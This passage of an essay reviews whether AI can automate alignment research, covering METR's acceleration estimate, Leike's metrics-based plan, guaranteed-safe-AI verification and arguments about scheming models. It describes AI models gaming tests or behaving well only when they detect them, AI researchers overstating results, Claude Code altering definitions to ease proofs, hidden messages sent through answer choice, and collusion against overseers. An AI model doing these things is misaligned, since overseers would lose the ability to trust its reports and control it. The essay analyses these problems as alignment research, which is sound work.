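If premise 2 is right, AI should already be speeding up AI research. Some of the published evidence is hard to interpret. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but that figure depends on what counts as leading. Patel also cites OpenAI's report that the heaviest users among its researchers increased their spending on internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer. This measures how much the researchers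 use AI, which may differ from how much they gain from it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence, because outsiders did the measuring. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

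METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an Anthropic index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

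Readers can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it's uncertain how far the result extends to messier work.

METR's guess is that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to another input, the compute that researchers use to test their ideas, and borrows a simple model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

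software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. With research compute held fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour, since 2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5. If research compute also doubles, doubling labour is enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

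Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more training compute, so if methods alone explain a doubling of overall progress, they must be improving about two to three times as fast. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour speed-up must be the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times, though this is very uncertain. Anthropic staff have informally reported about twelve times.

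None of these figures separates safety research from capabilities research. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between the two, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The assessment supports premise 2 but does not test premise 3. Alignment research at Anthropic may have sped up more than other research, less, or hardly at all. The missing check matters more if Tadepalli is right, since a safety team with faster researchers but no extra compute would gain less than a capabilities team with faster researchers and extra compute.

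The assessment also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described signs that it might soon be able to.

### Who defines the metric?

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answered several criticisms of the essay on 24 November. Jim, a reader who uses AI at work every day, said he sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and mentioned that GPT-6 could not replace a video editor. But Patel's argument only requires AI to excel at AI research, because Patel expects that to bring as much general progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

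Cindy Wu objects to the second premise. Wu wrote that "climbing a metric involves defining it", and that most of the work in building advanced AI is turning vague concepts into something a system can optimise without gaming it. In Wu's view, saying that AI will automate the data leaves out this work, which is the hard part.

Patel replied that AI research already has good metrics. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, has a built-in metric, the model's prediction error on text it has not seen. Other measures, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves, don't depend on a particular training method. Patel had also helped run a study comparing training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering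 it and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in another subject, so Patel sees no special obstacle to AI doing them.

These are good answers about capabilities. Pre-training is meant to lower prediction error, and a model that learns new games faster has gained something its developers want. The answers are much weaker for alignment, where Wu's description fits closely. Researchers have no equivalent of prediction error for honesty, and some think the most direct feedback would be too dangerous to collect.

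Patel's other reply was that a training method can carry over even when a particular model's skills do not. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work for general text and for images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, then applied them in many other areas. A method that makes models more honest on checkable questions might also work on uncheckable ones. But people could see that the transformer produced good images, and they lack the kind of measurement that would show whether the honesty method had worked on uncheckable questions.

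### Ideas that take a century to confirm

Even in mathematics, the most valuable ideas can be the hardest to check. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, recounted the history of group theory on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Grant Sanderson*). Group theory, the study of symmetry, grew out of the search for a formula that solves equations of degree five, like the one students learn for quadratics.

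Lagrange noticed that the known formulas were related to how expressions change when their variables swap places. For instance, the expression ab + cd takes only three different values however the four letters are rearranged, which helps to reduce an equation of degree four to one of degree three. To treat degree five in the same way, Lagrange needed an expression in five letters that takes only three or four values. No such expression exists, so Lagrange could not solve the problem, though the question was promising. About fifty years later, Abel proved that no general formula for degree five is possible. Galois then saw that mathematicians should study the symmetries themselves, but reviewers rejected the papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow. Liouville saw value in the notes about twenty years after Galois's death, and Jordan wrote something like the modern theory roughly twenty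 years after that. Physicists began using the theory to study particles in the twentieth century.

Patel called this a "hundred-year verification loop". A proof checker would have accepted Abel's theorem at once if someone had written it in Lean, but it could not have rewarded Lagrange for asking the right question. Human experts did badly too. Sanderson suggests rewarding ideas that explain a lot with little, which might capture part of what Galois saw. He doesn't think such a measure would be easy to build, though. Patel thinks AI will obviously learn to do this kind of work at some point, but probably through training that differs from today's RLVR.

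The essay responds that AI companies can make progress without ideas of this sort, but alignment researchers may depend on them more. When a team asks what would count as evidence that a future model is honest, it is partly looking for the right concepts, and a good proposal might go years without producing a result that anyone could score. The objection applies less to the engineering that takes up most of the researchers' time.

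Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In Patel's debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI systems will set off a long run of rapid improvement by using a fixed supply of chips ever more efficiently. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it above 50%. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that this feedback loop would continue through many improvements before fading, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Skills could still carry over from mathematics to alignment research under that forecast. Slower progress would delay the more capable models that might help with alignment, but it would also give people more time to check the research before they had to rely on it.

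## The view that alignment research can be made measurable

Jan Leike of Anthropic thinks researchers can already measure progress in much of their field. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he argues that AI systems are getting close to doing alignment research as well as people, even though some of that research will stay fuzzy.

Leike proposes an easier goal than aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Developers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They can supervise the model because alignment is their own field, so they can understand its work. The model then works on the harder problem. Leike reasons that if people could eventually have worked out how to align a superintelligence, a model of the same ability can too. Carlsmith, who favours a similar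 plan, adds that such a model would work much faster than people. He accepts that the problem might be too hard for any amount of human-level research, in which case the plan fails.

Leike discussed the plan in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023), when he and Ilya Sutskever led an OpenAI team that hoped to use it to align superintelligence within four years. By 2026 he could point to some progress. Claude had passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team uses, and in an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. The tools were a large benefit but still far from replacing the researchers.

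Leike's argument relies on three claims. The first is that many areas of alignment research have metrics that AI systems can optimise. The second is that researchers spend little of their time deciding what is worth studying. The third is that where a model makes those decisions badly, developers can compensate by having it try many ideas, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments.

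### What the metrics measure

Leike names performance gap recovered (PGR) as the metric for weak-to-strong supervision, scalable oversight (methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided), and unsupervised elicitation (trying to draw out a model's knowledge without labels). PGR can only be measured on questions with known answers, but the reason for doing this research is to handle questions that nobody can answer.

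Two of Leike's collaborators classify scalable oversight differently. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on failures that public benchmarks can score, such as deception and sycophancy. They contrast these with hard-to-supervise tasks, and give scalable oversight as an example. Both descriptions can be right if PGR measures progress on a stand-in for scalable oversight, but someone then has to show that the stand-in is a good one.

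Leike's metric for models that Anthropic releases is automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another grades the transcript. He calls it very imperfect but the best available. It misses misconduct that appears only in situations the auditor never tries, and misconduct that the grader mistakes for good behaviour.

A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic found that a training dataset was making Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, and removed it. The resulting model was less aware of being tested and misbehaved less. If test awareness had been producing most of the good behaviour, removing the dataset should have made the model behave worse. This is useful evidence, but it concerns one model, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models. When a reader asked whether training might be hiding signs of misalignment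 without removing it, he replied that he would be sceptical too if auditing were the only evidence. He also relies on tools that examine a model's internals and on the experience of millions of daily users.

Leike expects auditing to become harder to rely on as models improve. He writes that once people no longer understand what a model is doing, developers using today's methods would be trying to raise a score on a test they could not inspect or fully trust.

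Control means safeguards designed to work even against an uncooperative model. The metric for it is automated red-teaming, in which an AI attacks the safeguards and researchers count how often it gets through. A low count may mean that the safeguards are strong or that the attacker is weak.

Where no metric exists, Leike proposes writing a rubric, a list of criteria for good work. Automated researchers optimise against it, and people revise it until it is so hard to exploit that the results are interesting. For example, a rubric for research plans might award a point for including a control experiment. If a model starts adding control experiments that could never change the conclusion, the team can require ones that could. Because people can only fix loopholes they notice, this could work well for fuzzy tasks where they recognise a bad plan when they read it. But on a hard-to-supervise task,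 a bad plan may convince the people who wrote the rubric, and they would see no reason to revise it.

### Can many attempts make up for poor taste?

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the weak-to-strong experiment, suggests that AI systems might make up for weak taste by testing so many ideas that they find the ones a better judge would have chosen. Wen and colleagues question whether taste matters at all, if it only means choosing directions that turn out well. In their example, estimating the probability that each of the teacher's labels is correct sounds elegant, but a much simpler method might score higher.

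In their experiment, the PGR score determined which findings were worth keeping. Without a score, somebody needs the taste to judge that. Anthropic accepts much of this point when it says that the main bottleneck could move from having ideas to evaluating them.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They had Claude write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Discussing their differences and keeping only the confident judgements raised this to 68%. The final benchmark kept 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, on which the estimated human agreement was 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs, and most models did little better than chance. With so few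 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

The benchmark tests judgement before an experiment, whereas Leike's filter would be applied afterwards, once there are results. Judging results should be easier, but AI reviewers also struggle with finished work. Redwood Research reports that these reviewers' ratings can track real progress surprisingly poorly, partly because runs in which the AI cheats and overstates its results also achieve less. A filter that relies on such ratings could favour the runs with the most exaggerated reports.

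Replication helps filter out lucky results. Suppose a useless idea has a 5% chance of looking good in one experiment. Among 1,000 useless ideas, about 50 will look good the first time, but on average only 0.125 will also pass two independent repeats (50 × 0.05 × 0.05). But repeating an experiment doesn't remove an error in its design. If an honesty test actually measures whether a model notices that it is being tested, repeating the test will give the same misleading result every time.

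### The bootstrapping claim

Leike doesn't think that most alignment research is measurable today. In April 2026, when Anthropic published the weak-to-strong experiment, Leike (2026) wrote on X that most of the field is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate. He gave this as the reason for choosing weak-to-strong supervision, since progress on it would let AI work on fuzzier problems where people can give only weak guidance. Wen and colleagues call this bootstrapping. As Anthropic describes it, the process would go roughly as follows:

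1. AI agents search for a training method that achieves a high PGR on questions with known answers.
2. People then take the place of the weak teacher. They label work that they can judge only roughly, for instance by saying which of two research projects has the better scope.
3. Developers use the method to train a strong model on these labels, and the model becomes a better judge than the people who taught it.
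4. The strong model acts as the verifier for fuzzy research problems, so the loop can run on them.

The tasks in steps 1 and 2 can at least take the same form. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike's examples of fuzzy tasks include deciding whether a statement is true and whether an AI agent harmed someone during a long series of actions. Both are yes-or-no questions, like those in the weak-to-strong experiment.

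But a method that works in step 1 may fail in step 3 if people make different kinds of mistakes from a small model. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of research plans and choose the better plan 700 times. If the 300 mistakes are scattered at random, the strong model may find no simple rule that fits the labels better than "choose the better plan", which matches 70% of them. If people instead always choose the more confidently written plan, "choose the more confident plan" matches every label. Training then rewards the strong model for learning their bias, even though people are equally accurate in both cases. PGR would reflect this difference only if the experiment's weak teacher had similar biases.

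The strong model must also have the relevant knowledge already. Burns and colleagues suggested that their results arose because the labels only had to point the large model towards what it knew. A model plausibly has that knowledge for grammar or arithmetic, but *TASTE* gives some reason to doubt that it does for research judgement. The low scores don't settle the matter, because a model might know more than it shows when simply asked to choose.

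Finally, developers could not calculate PGR in step 3, so they would have to look for indirect evidence. Carlsmith suggests training a model on physics problems of difficulty level 1 and testing it on level 2, which people can still check, before relying on it at level 3. This is a sensible test, but a model that had learned to give answers that look right to people could also pass it, because people judge correctly at levels 1 and 2 and the answers that look right to them there are right.

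The bootstrapping claim is therefore a hypothesis, and a high PGR on one set of tasks cannot establish it. It would be more convincing if the same method worked in many fields and with teachers whose mistakes follow a pattern. So far, the best method from the weak-to-strong experiment has carried over well to mathematics but less well to code.

### Judging the work and judging how it was made

Leike's plan assumes that people can check a human-level AI researcher by reading its work. Carlsmith calls this output-focused evaluation and contrasts it with process-focused evaluation, which looks at how the work was produced. A physicist can assess a string theory textbook by reading its arguments, while someone outside the field can ask about the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most real judgements use both. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and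 because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent it, so the same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

When people review a colleague's research, they rely partly on reading the paper and partly on trust, since they usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. A code review that catches honest mistakes can miss a bug that someone hid on purpose. Reviewers may know less about an AI researcher's intentions, so being able to evaluate human research doesn't guarantee that they can evaluate similar work by AI.

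Developers can get evidence about the process by studying how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to harder ones, as in the physics example, or by examining the model's internal workings. Carlsmith thinks this evidence matters more when the output is harder to judge. A model that deliberately misleads its developers could corrupt the behavioural evidence, and perhaps the evidence from its internals.

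Carlsmith ranks tasks where a number goes up as the easiest of three kinds of research to evaluate, followed by normal science, which experiments or formal mathematics can test. He considers experimental alignment research unusually well placed among the sciences because researchers can inspect a model's internals as well as its behaviour, and experiments run at computer speed. For example, when one team found that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways, other researchers could test possible explanations by changing the training data.

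Conceptual work, the hardest to evaluate, includes describing new ways AI could become dangerous and making an overall case that a system is safe. Work is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense if no test for it exists when someone needs to judge it. Einstein's theory of relativity therefore doesn't qualify, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

Carlsmith proposes a broader kind of bootstrapping than Anthropic's. Developers would automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. In one experiment, researchers would keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields could reproduce them with the model's help. In another, they would plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether people who had missed the errors could find them with AI assistance.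 Both experiments have known answers, so researchers could compare many methods.

He is cautiously optimistic that developers could build the first human-level AI researcher without major conceptual advances. Deciding whether it was safe to use would still require some conceptual work, because someone would have to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

### Fuzzy choices in routine work

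Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote Bowkis and colleagues' paper, doubts that anyone can separate the fuzzy parts of research from the rest. In his comment under Leike's essay, Pfau argues that a new codebase involves dozens of small judgement calls, that developers can't pick them out for special checking, and that checking them all would cost too much.

Suppose an AI system writes the code for an honesty test that produces 1,000 answers, 40 of them dishonest. The code discards 50 answers that don't follow the required format, and 30 of those are dishonest, because evasive answers often ignore the format. The measured rate of dishonesty is then 10 out of 950, or about 1%, when the true rate is 4%. The code runs without errors, and discarding badly formatted answers is common practice. A researcher would probably record the whole job as engineering, so the small share of time that Leike reports for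 taste may leave out many decisions of this kind.

Leike replied that most of these choices arguably don't matter much, and that people will keep reviewing the important results for some time. He is probably right about most of them, such as how to arrange the files. But a reviewer would have to look at the step where answers were discarded to learn that they mattered, because the headline result doesn't show it. Leike also acknowledged that improving models on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's biggest weak points, and that his team has made little progress on it. Chen and colleagues offer a partial safeguard. They make AI agents describe each method before seeing its results, and an AI monitor rejects code that doesn't match the description. This exposes hidden choices, but a poor choice can still pass if the agent describes it accurately.

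Pfau also worried that models' judgement would become less reliable as they moved beyond the work that people know how to assess. Leike answered that a human-level researcher doesn't need to go far beyond human ability, so developers can train it on decisions by today's alignment researchers. Pfau then raised the concern that models might become good at research in ways nobody can follow. Like a senior scientist, an AI system that produces many papers' worth of work in a week could develop its own sense of what is promising and be unable to put it into words. People would then have to let that judgement direct the research or give up much of the speed. If they let it, they could no longer rely on understanding the system's work, which was Leike's reason for thinking they could supervise it.

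## The view that alignment questions can be stated as theorems

People can rely on a machine-checked proof without following it or trusting whoever wrote it. This suggests another plan for alignment research, in which researchers write alignment questions in a language that a proof checker accepts, then let AI systems that excel at proving theorems work on them.

An undergraduate made this case at the end of December 2024 in the essay *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*. The essay predicted that AI would become extremely good at Lean proofs while it was still poor at long, open-ended projects, and urged theorists to prepare by agreeing on formal definitions and each listing 100 to 1,000 questions. The undergraduate then spent a few weeks learning Lean and found that most of the necessary objects, such as Nash equilibria and computational complexity, had no formal definitions in it yet.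 AI systems can now do much of the proving, so the plan depends mainly on whether people can state the right questions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety. They think testing cannot provide one, because testers can miss a failure and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Their guarantee needs three components:

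- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect everything relevant to safety.
- A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it fails.

Suppose an AI controls a pump that fills a 100-litre tank. In the world model, the pump adds at most 5 litres a minute and customers draw an unknown amount. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100 litres. A small safety program checks the level every minute and, if it is above 95 litres, switches the pump off for that minute regardless of the AI's commands. The proof has two cases. If the level is 95 litres or less at a check, the pump can add at most 5 litres before the next one, so the level cannot pass 100. If the level is above 95, the pump is off, so the level cannot rise. A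 tank that starts at or below 100 litres therefore never exceeds that level.

The proof doesn't require anyone to predict how much water customers will use. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, calls a model like this a sound overapproximation in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), meaning that its claims are true but it leaves a lot unspecified. The proof also doesn't depend on how the AI works. Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) takes this idea furthest, proposing that even an inscrutable AI should have to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. A simple program, which Omohundro calls a gatekeeper, would check the proof and block the action if the proof failed.

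An AI could still pass on a hidden message by choosing among several safe answers. To prevent this, Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline.

All these proofs are about the world model, which may be wrong. If a valve sticks open, for example, water keeps flowing after the safety program switches off the pump, and the tank overflows even though the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues propose including the risk of model error in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99% over 10 steps and 37% over 1,000. Ammann therefore suggests short guarantees that developers keep renewing, along with monitors that compare the model's predictions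 with real measurements and switch to a backup controller when the two don't match.

Ordinary software is a more promising target for formal verification, because programmers know its rules exactly. Ammann's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has been fully verified. Verification like this has taken a lot of expert labour, but Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* argues that AI could bring it to critical infrastructure in years instead of decades. Verified software could make it harder for a model to break out of its computers, or for thieves to steal it, but it would not show whether the model was honest.

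### Theoretical problems that a prover could attack

Other researchers want theorems about agents and neural networks in general. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Xiaoyu He, who considers many unsolved problems in AI safety "substantively mathematical". *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a number of these problems for mathematicians new to the field. The Alignment Research Center looks for formal explanations of why neural networks behave as they do. It has contributed both technical and conceptual questions to another list of open problems, according to *contributing to an open problems list* (Kumar, 2025).

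One of Levine's topics is cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. In fact they cooperate, and the argument is short:

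1. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and let □φ mean "φ has a proof".
2. If φ had a proof, each FairBot would find what it needed and cooperate. So □φ implies φ, and the formal system in which the FairBots search can prove this implication.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that whenever such a system proves "□φ implies φ", it also proves φ.
4. So φ has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate.

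Human researchers found this result and supplied the main idea, but part of the later work is an alignment-related case of automated proof. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised the theory in Lean, with an automated pipeline that writes proofs that particular pairs of programs cooperate. Levine also asks how long a proof the programs must be able to search for before they cooperate, and states the question precisely enough for an AI prover to attempt. The subject matters for safety partly because AI agents that can read each other's code might also collude against the people they work for. But today's language models do not decide what to do by searching for proofs about each other, so applying the theorem to them would require a further argument.

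Another of Levine's problems, closer to current practice, concerns sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a network's internal activity into separate concepts. Mathematicians have proved that methods of this kind find the true components if only a few are active at once and they occur in well-spread combinations. In real networks, related concepts tend to appear together, and a sparse autoencoder might merge them. Levine asks for the exact conditions under which it recovers the right concepts. An answer would help researchers judge how far to trust the concepts it finds in a model, though they would still need to check that the model met the conditions.

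Many theoretical questions cannot yet be given to a theorem prover. In the online discussion *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, one commenter calls many of them either ill-defined or intractable. For example, some decision theorists want to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a false one, so someone must first decide what a sensible answer would look like, which is a philosophical task. The commenter warns that researchers must make such problems precise without losing their relevance to AI.

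### The specification gap

The specification gap is the difference between a formal statement and what its writer meant. Levine imagines a tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted. For instance, the mathematician might want a proof that x² + y² ≥ 2xy for all real numbers but get one that covers only positive numbers.

The risk varies even within mathematics. When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's October release, its Lean statements were still unconfirmed, but the one for the partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis worried them less. It is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's standard definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for rigging.

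Automatic formalisation, in which AI translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language, has improved quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a paper from Meta in May 2026 claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks but was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the formalisation worked. By November, Anthropic could formalise the proof in 30 hours. The company Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups.

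The translator can also introduce errors when it has a reason to make the proof easier. In *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a researcher planning such a project reports that Claude Code sometimes changed definitions to simplify a proof. The researcher proposes that people write the definitions and statements and leave only the proofs to AI. This helps when the statements are much shorter than the proofs. The project might also test how well people spot deliberately misleading formalisations.

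Mathematicians usually have a precise informal statement to compare with the Lean version, and can test a new definition by proving familiar facts about it. Alignment researchers often have no precise statement to start from, but trying to write one can still be useful. *Scaling the Mathematics Open Problem Benchmark* lists clarifying what conjectures mean as one purpose of Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean. Similarly, trying to formalise an alignment question could expose a confusion even if no proof followed.

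### Stating that a model does not deceive its user

Suppose a user asks an AI agent whether its new code works. The agent ran ten tests and two failed, but it replies, "All ten tests passed." A formal version of "the model does not deceive its user" should rule out this reply.

One option is to require that the model never makes a false claim. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines safety this way and proves that it conflicts with the paper's definitions of trust and human-level ability. As a definition of honesty, the requirement is sometimes too strict, because an agent would violate it by innocently repeating a wrong number from a faulty test program. It is also sometimes too loose, because an agent could satisfy it while replying "Eight tests passed" to a user who would wrongly assume that only eight were run.

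The ordinary meaning of deception involves beliefs and aims. A definition closer to it would say that, for every conversation x and every claim p,

not [ Believes(model, x, not p) and Aims(model, x, Believes(user, p)) ]

In words, the model never tries to make the user believe something the model believes is false. Lean would accept this once someone had defined the terms, but it would also accept bad definitions. If "Believes" were false for every model and every claim, the theorem would be easy to prove but useless.

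"Every conversation" is easy to define formally. If conversations have a maximum length, the set of possible ones is enormous but finite, and the model's calculations on each are well defined. Proving anything about those calculations is harder. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools.

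"Believes" is harder to define. Dalrymple and colleagues note that verifying a claim about an AI's beliefs requires a reliable way to extract them, and that a rule against lying raises similar problems. A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine explains, shows how behaviour can reveal some of what an agent believes. Imagine an agent that wants to cure a patient and must choose between two treatments. A hidden switch decides which treatment can work. Treatment A works with probability a if the switch is on, and treatment B works with probability b if it is off. Experimenters tell the agent the probability α that the switch is on, then vary α. An agent that chooses well changes treatment where

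α · a = (1 − α) · b

If it changes at α = 0.25, then a = 3b, so the agent acts as if A were three times as effective as B. Richens and Everitt generalise this to almost all decision problems of a certain type. If an agent chooses nearly optimally across enough such changes, its choices reveal an approximate model of cause and effect.

But their method requires the experimenters to know the agent's goal. Levine points out that behaviour cannot reveal both goals and beliefs without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. Deception depends on both an agent's goals and its beliefs. An agent that says "All ten tests passed" might believe it and want to inform the user, or know it is false and want to mislead them.

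A definition could replace "Aims" with "causes", so that it covers any reply that leads the user to a false belief. The specification would then need a model of the user. Because people are unpredictable, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and verifying safety for all of them. That works for the water tank, where the pump can stay off no matter what customers do. But some user could misread almost any sentence, so a rule that covered every possible reader would forbid nearly everything a model might say. Narrowing the range would require a reliable theory of how people interpret what they read.

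A much narrower statement can be proved, that in every run the number of passed tests in the reply equals the number in the test log. A programmer can guarantee this by having ordinary software copy the number into the reply. This would prevent the original lie, but the model could still add that the two failures don't matter, even when it has evidence that they do.

### Guarantees about the physical world

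Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs will not provide strong guarantees about AI acting in the physical world, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that the known laws of physics cover everyday conditions, that engineers already have formal models of their own fields, and that people can design new systems to be easy to verify. Another commenter objected that the basic laws are little help on their own, since nobody could use them to predict in detail how water freezes under pressure without having done experiments on water.

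The two sides disagree in particular about machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that these machines come with safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to people, and said it would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that the proposal was much narrower. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. Such a proof is far more feasible, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are harmless.

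Ammann thinks proofs could cover some of the biology too. To show that a virus cannot infect people, researchers would model how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, without simulating a whole body. They would reject the virus if any interaction might let it enter a cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. It relies on models of protein interaction that never miss a way for a virus to enter, and Ammann acknowledges that the wider plan for biological defence is beyond current capabilities.

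Some harms are hard to specify even when everything involved is software. One commenter under Dickson's essay describes a program that sends a series of innocent-looking requests to a database elsewhere on the internet and triggers an unknown bug. Programmers can specify how their own program should behave and prove that it does. To prove that it never damages any other system, they would need a description of every other system and its bugs. They could forbid the program from affecting anything outside itself, but then it would be useless for most purposes.

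In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young considers such limits fundamental and reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This difficulty matters less if designers can choose systems whose safety is easy to prove, as Omohundro recommends.

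Supporters also say that critics exaggerate what they promise. Martinez Suñe points out that the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality, and that researchers would do better to study the threats directly. Ammann replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so that others can inspect them. That is an advantage, but it does not guarantee that the assumptions are true.

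Ammann thinks the approach works best in areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. A sceptic complained in the comments that supporters discuss narrow, well-understood systems when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when arguing that guarantees are necessary. An AI doing alignment research would also produce much of its work in natural language. If it proposed a new honesty test, a gatekeeper might stop it from tampering with the laboratory's computers, but people would still have to judge whether the test measured honesty.

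## The view that weak checking will yield convincing errors

People judging whether a new test measures honesty can be wrong and never find out. Because of this, Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could persuade developers to deploy a dangerous model, even if the AI agents producing it have no wish to mislead anyone.

In the plan they examine, today's agents help people study the next model. If that model seems safe, developers deploy it, and it helps people study its successor. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of research into one estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The assessment can be a formal document or one expert's judgement. It also has to estimate whether people will be able to check the new model's research, since the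 next assessment will depend on that research.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that developers will deploy a misaligned model because the research looks convincing and nobody has noticed its errors. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The first agents might already be scheming and sabotage the work, or nobody might find a way to align the next model, though developers would then at least know that they had failed.

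### From proxies to a mistaken assessment

The argument goes as follows:

1. Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable model is aligned, because that would mean giving it the opportunity to do serious harm. Researchers study proxies instead, such as honesty tests, readings of the model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models.
2. Somebody must decide what the results imply for the new model, and then combine them into one estimate. Human judgement on both tasks is systematically flawed.
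3. Agents that learn from this judgement will make the errors it overlooks, and reviewers who rely on the same judgement will approve them.
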